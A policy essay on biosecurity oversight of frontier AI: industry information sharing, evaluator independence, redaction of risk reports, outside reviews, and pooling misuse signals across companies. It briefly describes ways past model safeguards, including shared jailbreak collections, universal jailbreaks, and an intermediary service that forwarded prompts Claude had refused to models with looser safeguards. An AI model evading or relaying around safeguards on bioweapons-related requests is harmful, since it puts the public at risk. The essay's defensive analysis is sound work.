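The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing information. Its members signed an agreement to share information in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what it would cover. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and between firms. The director, Meserole (2026), names six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

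The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information: flaws in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", which include help with biological weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members had shared information of these kinds by February 2026. Its examples are collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use requests. All of this helps companies strengthen their safeguards, but the update contains no figures and no example of a company warning the others about a biology test result. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

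Independent evaluators give officials an interpretation of test results that doesn't come from the developer. Mueller and Donoughe report that in 2025 SecureBio gave a national security briefing on frontier models, spoke to a Commerce Department advisory committee on export controls, and briefed CAISI staff working on biology standards. SecureBio also licenses its tests to several leading developers, has a research contract with CAISI, and receives grants from the Frontier Model Forum. Few groups have the necessary skills, so some overlap between these roles is hard to avoid. A multi-year grant from the funder Coefficient Giving makes SecureBio less dependent on any one client, but it would still lose income and access if developers stopped cooperating.

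### The case for and against publishing

Publishing a biology test in full can do harm because readers can learn from the questions which difficult steps matter, and from the answers how to do them. Publishing chat logs from a model without safeguards could be worse, because they show the model working through a whole problem.

Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, since developers may train later models on them, even by accident. Suppose a model can solve 30% of a test's questions and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of all the questions. It would score about 44%, and nobody could tell from the score that the extra 14 points came from memory.

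If developers withhold the details of their tests, outsiders cannot check whether the questions were hard or the graders fair. They have to trust the company that wants to release the model. Developers could publish much of what outsiders need, such as the number of participants and what the control group could use, without revealing any of the questions.

Redaction is the simplest compromise, but developers also redact for reasons other than safety. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) withholds information that could help attackers, but it also withholds proprietary information and preliminary analyses that the company was still refining. For its 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave narrower grounds, saying it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse or would reveal more commercially sensitive material than the public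 benefit justified. That is a better rule, but readers of the public version can't tell whether Anthropic applied it fairly.

Anthropic made the passages it redacted from the public report available to its technical staff, including an internal team that stress-tests such reports, and promised them to some outside reviewers. Vetted reviewers who see both versions can tell the public whether the redacted passages support the conclusion, without revealing them.

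Evaluators can also sequester test data, which means keeping the questions from developers. SecureBio, for example, does not publish its pathogen and molecular biology tests. Sequestering is rarely complete, because evaluators have to send the questions to the developer's computers if the model runs there. When SecureBio licenses a test to a developer, it has to rely on the developer not to train on the questions.

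Sharing only a summary reveals even less. SecureBio combines several benchmarks into one score, the Bio Capabilities Index, so that policymakers can follow the trend without seeing any questions. The index has risen across successive generations of models, but some newer models score lower than older ones from the same company because they refuse more questions. A summary like this should therefore report refusals separately.

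No rule will settle every decision about disclosure. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, by Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at RAND, offers guidance on these decisions for biological research generally.

### The first outside review of an unredacted biology report

SecureBio carried out the first outside review of the unredacted chemical and biological section of a company's risk report, Anthropic's report of February 2026. The section treated novel weapons as a separate threat and included evidence on how available highly effective universal jailbreaks were and how the company dealt with them. Such evidence is hard to publish in full because details of an attack that still works would help people repeat it.

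According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, Andrew Liu wrote the review, which SecureBio describes as "the first of its kind". That is true of chemical and biological risks, but METR (2026) had already reviewed the unredacted sabotage report and its redactions in March 2026.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written later by outside readers, cites SecureBio's review as a model. It says that an assessor given all the non-public data behind a company's judgement, and answers to follow-up questions, could draw public conclusions about the risk. The questions matter as much as the data, because a reviewer can ask why the company chose a particular threshold or left out an experiment.

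A company may also revise a report while it is under review. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of another section of the February report, which covers the risk that AI automates research and development. METR explained how the two versions differed and expected Anthropic to change the public text in line with the updated one. Readers could follow what had changed, which they can't do when a company revises a document privately.

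Outsiders who read a company's evidence may still miss what the company has overlooked. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers against biological weapons had not covered its human feedback platforms, where contractors work with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The gap was still open when the February report came out. An outsider would probably have had to inspect the systems as well as the argument to find it.

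Outside reviews of biological risk have not become routine. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final version to assess other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. In June, Anthropic (2026) had proposed that governments require developers to use external evaluators and disclose the results, and the company's own record over the following months is a good argument for such a rule.

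### Signs of misuse that no single company can read

Tests show what people might do with a model, and companies' records may add evidence of what people are trying to do. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, published by RAND on 18 August 2026, argues for bringing these records together. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, previously worked at NIST building up the federal government's capacity to test AI models. Guerra said in an interview published by RAND (2026) that the study considered disasters at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic.

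The strategy combines nine measures, because an attacker might get past any one of them. They include limits on dangerous information and weapon materials, and ways to detect an attempt early. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, since an attack is less attractive if it is likely to fail.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises the case for detection. Access controls may stop individuals with few resources, but a state or a well-funded group can often get around them. Someone preparing an attack might try several AI models, contact several DNA makers and buy materials from separate vendors. Each company would see only ambiguous activity, and the pattern would appear only when someone combined the records. RAND concludes that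 detecting such a pattern requires central infrastructure, which no single organisation can provide.

A simplified example shows how much pooling could help. Suppose a million honest customers and eight attackers all use the same AI model, DNA maker and equipment supplier. Each company's alarm catches half the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers. Each company would then flag about 10,004 people, four of them attackers. If the alarms' errors were unrelated, all three companies would flag only about two of the same people, one of them an attacker.

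In practice the errors would be related, because a virologist asks about viruses, orders viral DNA and buys laboratory equipment. If honest customers who set off the first alarm had a one-in-five chance of setting off each of the others, the shared list would contain about 400 honest people and one attacker. That is still far fewer than 10,004, but investigators would need to know more about each person's work. Seven of the eight attackers would be missing from the list.

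Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a case in which signs of misuse may have been scattered across several developers' records. In May the company's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, the application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The request had come through an intermediary service that passed prompts rejected by Claude to models with looser safeguards. Anthropic could see the request it had refused, but another developer's records might show whether the researchers got their answer elsewhere.

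Anthropic shared findings from such cases with governments and other developers where it thought this appropriate, but did not publicly name the institutions or countries. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. The company could not be certain whether anyone intended harm, and the people in its case studies were working scientists.

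The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who read Anthropic's report before publication, thought it supported concerns that bad actors were trying to use advanced AI covertly. Her view goes further than Anthropic's evidence about intent. Records from a DNA maker or a laboratory's safety committee might have helped to establish what the users intended.

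### What a central body would need

Companies would need legal permission to hand over records about customers who may have done nothing wrong, and some protection from lawsuits when they report in good faith. The Frontier Model Forum also wants clearer protections and suggests learning from cybersecurity, where companies have more experience sharing threat information. In 2015 Congress gave American companies legal protection for sharing data on cyber threats. But a warning that names a biologist reveals more personal information than the address of an attacking computer, so the rules for biosecurity would have to be stricter.

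Participants in a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* favoured sharing information in ways that preserve privacy. For example, each company could turn its customers' details into codes, and a central body would learn a customer's name only if several companies sent the same code. This would fail if an attacker gave each company a different identity. Stricter identity checks would make that harder, but companies would then have to collect more personal data about all their other customers.

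Antitrust law also complicates information sharing because many of the participants compete. An agreement among rival companies to refuse the same customer could look like a boycott, and companies discussing threats could end up discussing their product plans. The Forum says its arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, so the problem seems manageable among six companies. A central body could reduce the risk further by sending out warnings and leaving each company to decide separately what to do.

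The strongest objection is that a false match could cut an innocent scientist off from AI models, DNA and equipment all at once, with no explanation. A right of appeal would help, but telling someone about a warning could also alert a real attacker. The database would be a tempting target, since it would list people who work on dangerous organisms and what they were trying to do. It would also miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, and companies in other countries might refuse to take part.

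These objections apply to a system that collects every alarm, but much less to a narrow one. A central body could accept only cases that a company had already investigated, and delete them after a fixed period if nothing matched. At Anthropic's rate of about 35 a month, a small team could probably handle the reports from several developers.

### Guaranteed access for evaluators

A central body would not give anyone a right to test the models. SecureBio points out that developers often set the scope of outside tests and are not obliged to act on the findings. It proposes that the federal government require an independent biology evaluation of any model it buys or uses. It also proposes some liability protection for developers that submit their models for testing and address the risks found.

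The second part gives developers an incentive to act but does not require them to. A developer that did not sell to the government or want the protection could ignore both parts. Legislators would also have to define what counts as dealing with a risk. If adding any filter were enough, a company could gain protection with little effort, so the law should require a second test to confirm that the fix worked. The protection should not cover risks that the developer concealed. Otherwise, people harmed by an attack could lose their claim against a company that had misled the evaluators. SecureBio sells tests of this kind and would probably benefit from the rule, which is a reason for the government to approve several evaluators.

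In 2026 Virginia directed a state commission to study whether expert bodies could check AI systems against safety benchmarks and give a seal of approval to those that pass. A seal might influence customers, but the scheme would be voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail could choose not to be checked.

Developers have similar reasons for controlling access and for redaction. An unprotected model could help someone who intends harm, and its test results may reveal commercial secrets. Written findings could also become evidence in a lawsuit, which is one reason SecureBio offers liability protection. These are good reasons to vet evaluators, secure the test site and limit what evaluators publish. They do not justify letting the developer choose which biological risks to test, because a company could then avoid a bad result by not testing for that risk.
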